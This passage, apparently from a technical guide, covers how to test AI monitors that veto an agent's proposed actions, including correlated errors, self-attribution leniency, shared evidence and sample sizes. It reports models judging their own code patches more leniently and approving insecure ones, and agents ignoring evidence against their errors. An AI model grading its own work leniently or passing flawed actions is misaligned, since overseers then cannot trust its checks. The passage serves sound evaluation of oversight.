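Suppose a component with ten seconds per verdict wrongly approves 10 of 100 dangerous actions. With one second, it reaches a verdict on only 80 of them and wrongly approves eight. Its verdicts are as accurate as before, but a fail-open system would let 28 dangerous actions through, while a fail-closed system would let through eight. A hurried person is more likely to respond to all 100 and get 28 wrong. The tester should count wrong verdicts and missing verdicts separately, because a single miss rate would not distinguish these cases.

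### When the veto shares the acting model's errors

A collection of dangerous actions from many sources can badly misrepresent the ones a veto component will have to check. Suppose a dangerous action is possible in each of 1,000 situations, and the acting model proposes it in only 50. If a tester shows the veto component all 1,000 dangerous actions, 950 of them are actions the model didn't propose.

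| Situations | Number | Veto misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting model proposes the dangerous action | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Acting model avoids it | 950 | 80 | 8.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The test gives a miss rate of 10%. In use, however, the component sees only the 50 actions that the acting model proposes, and it misses 20 of them. The 80 other misses never matter, because nobody attempts those actions. The probability of harm is

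$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{dangerous proposal}) \times P(\text{veto misses} \mid \text{dangerous proposal})$$

The correct calculation is 5% × 40%, or 20 harmful actions in 1,000 situations. Using the general miss rate would give 5% × 10%, or five. A component that missed 20% of dangerous actions from every source would have twice the miss rate in the general test but let through only ten harmful actions.

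Such a gap could arise because the two models lack the same knowledge, because they rely on the same misleading evidence, or because a model is more likely to approve its own work.

#### Leniency towards one's own actions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models for leniency. A model wrote a code patch or took an action with a tool, then rated how correct or risky it was. In one condition, the model gave the rating in the same reply or later in the same conversation. In another, it rated the identical patch or action in a new conversation, presented as something a user had supplied.

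The team measured how well the ratings separated code patches that passed their tests from patches that failed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. It was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 later in the same conversation and 0.89 in the same reply. Under the usual normal-curve assumptions, these correspond to d' values of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7.

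Ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches, so the model became worse at telling good patches from bad ones, and changing its threshold would not fully fix this. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Letting the model reason more did not consistently help.

The effect depended on the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment bias, in which people keep investing in a failing course of action because they started it.

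Monitors are usually tested on a fixed set of examples, which would miss the problem. When the same monitor rated patches from another model, the AUROC was 0.99 even if the patch appeared as the monitor's own earlier reply. A developer who ran only this kind of test would greatly overestimate how well the monitor judges its own work. The scenarios were simple and short, so the size of the effect in a long agent session is unknown.

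*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related weakness in models, which often fixed an error that came from outside but not the same error in their own output. Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the average across 14 open models was 64.5%, but that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models evidently could find the errors but often did not.

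Judges can still be lenient toward their own outputs when they work from a fixed list of criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this leniency was stronger when judges recognised an output as their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many earlier measures of this preference did not separate bias from quality, since a strong model's own answers may be better. The experiments by Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem because the rated action is identical in both conditions.

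Claude Code and Codex both send proposed actions to a separate model call, which should avoid most of the leniency that arises when an agent judges the safety of its own actions in the middle of a task.

#### Shared gaps in knowledge

A new conversation does not remove errors that come from training. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; guessing would have produced 33%. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, and guessing would have produced 13%.

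Choosing a model from another company helped only slightly. After the team allowed for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often in the first dataset and 7 points more in the second. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports stronger agreement on errors, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%).

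These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas a veto has only two possible verdicts. The tester needs the veto's miss rate, which is how often it fails when the acting model has already failed. Multiple-choice agreement does not directly give that rate.

Evidence from reviewing tasks is more relevant and less discouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when judging agents' work. On average, their mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding tasks. But if two judges each erred independently on a third of cases, their mistakes would overlap by 20%. If these three judges were more accurate than that, even the low figures would mean their errors were related.

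Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Two reviews by the same model in new conversations caught 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original. Song warns that the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output and cannot be verified.

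#### Shared evidence

Two very different models can make the same mistake if they read the same false statement. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence against the error was present before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A language model made these judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They are still a reason to give a veto component evidence that the acting model did not use, such as the actual state of a file.

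Wang and colleagues also describe a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable failure came through a source the monitors shared. A rule that counted independent sources was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, but blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

Adding more checks of the same kind reduces missed errors less than it appears to. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a series of checks that must all approve an action. Some errors are much harder to detect than others, so an error that passes one check is more likely to pass the next. Suppose each check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3. Five independent checks would together miss 0.24% of errors, but in Han's model five checks miss about 4.9%, roughly twenty times as many.

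A tester can estimate this correlation by running the check twice on each dangerous action. If m is the share missed on a single run and m₂ the share missed on both, it is

$$\rho = \frac{m_2 - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

If two checks each miss 30% of the actions (m = 0.30) and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action 9% of the time. If both miss 15.3% of the actions, the correlation between their misses is 0.3. These numbers come from a mathematical model and simulated data, not from a working agent, but the measurement needs no special theory.

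#### Finding where the shared errors come from

The tester can collect dangerous actions that the acting model proposed and show each one to the acting model in the same conversation, the same model in a new conversation, and a different model that reads the same evidence. If the acting model catches more of them in a new conversation, that suggests it was lenient in the original one. If the different model catches still more, that suggests the acting model has the same gaps in knowledge when it reviews as when it acts, though the different model may simply be better. To check this, the tester should give both models dangerous actions from an unrelated agent. If the different model's advantage is much larger on the acting model's own proposals, shared errors are the better explanation.

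The remaining possibility is that the models fail because they lack evidence. Researchers can test this by withholding evidence from the reviewers or adding it. If every reviewer improves when it is given the actual state of the files, this explanation is correct.

### How many cases a test needs

A component that makes no misses in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

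$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No misses in 300 dangerous cases therefore puts the upper bound at about 1%. The table gives the bound for other results.

| Dangerous cases | No misses | One miss | Five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.35% |

Even if the classifier had caught all 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's set, the result could not have established a miss rate below about 5.6%. Requiring zero misses can also reject a good component. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would complete 300 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. A tester who wants to avoid rejecting such a component needs more cases and should allow a few misses.

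The test cases have to be dangerous actions that the acting model itself proposed. If it proposes one in 5% of risky situations, the tester needs about 6,000 situations to collect 300 cases. A smaller sample can still reveal a large problem. If the veto component misses 20 of 50 proposals, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 28% to 54%, which excludes the 10% that a general test suggested.

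Testing for false alarms takes a larger sample because safe actions are much more common than dangerous ones. Even with no false alarms in 300 safe cases, the true rate could still be 1%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, that rate would produce about ten false blocks for every dangerous action. To bring the upper bound on the rate down to 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 safe cases with no false alarms. Safe cases are easy to collect from ordinary work.

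Most of the tests in the battery compare two conditions, such as early and late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 200 dangerous cases in each condition. Using the same cases in both conditions reduces this number. For example, if 12% of cases change from blocked to approved and 2% change the other way, about 110 cases are enough.

All of these figures assume independent cases. Ten versions of the same database deletion are not ten independent tests, because a component that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand the others. Suppose 300 cases consist of ten versions of each of 30 tasks, and verdicts within a task have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of cases by

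$$1 + (10-1) \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

The test is then equivalent to only about 55 independent cases, so even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be roughly 5% instead of 1%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using tasks, not individual steps, as the units of analysis. Jia similarly based the main conclusions on the seven collections of prompts. Removing the veto lowered the veto score in all seven, which would happen by chance one time in 128 if increases and decreases were equally likely.

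In real use, nobody has labelled the dangerous actions in advance, and reviewing only the blocked actions can't reveal the dangerous ones that got through. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a working transaction agent's automatic judge with a thorough human review and found that the judge had caught 22% of the confirmed problem patterns in one batch and almost none in another. People therefore have to review a random sample of the actions that the component approved. If one approval in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 will contain only about three dangerous approvals. Reviewers can find more by sampling approvals for risky tools more heavily, if they correct for this when calculating the overall miss rate.
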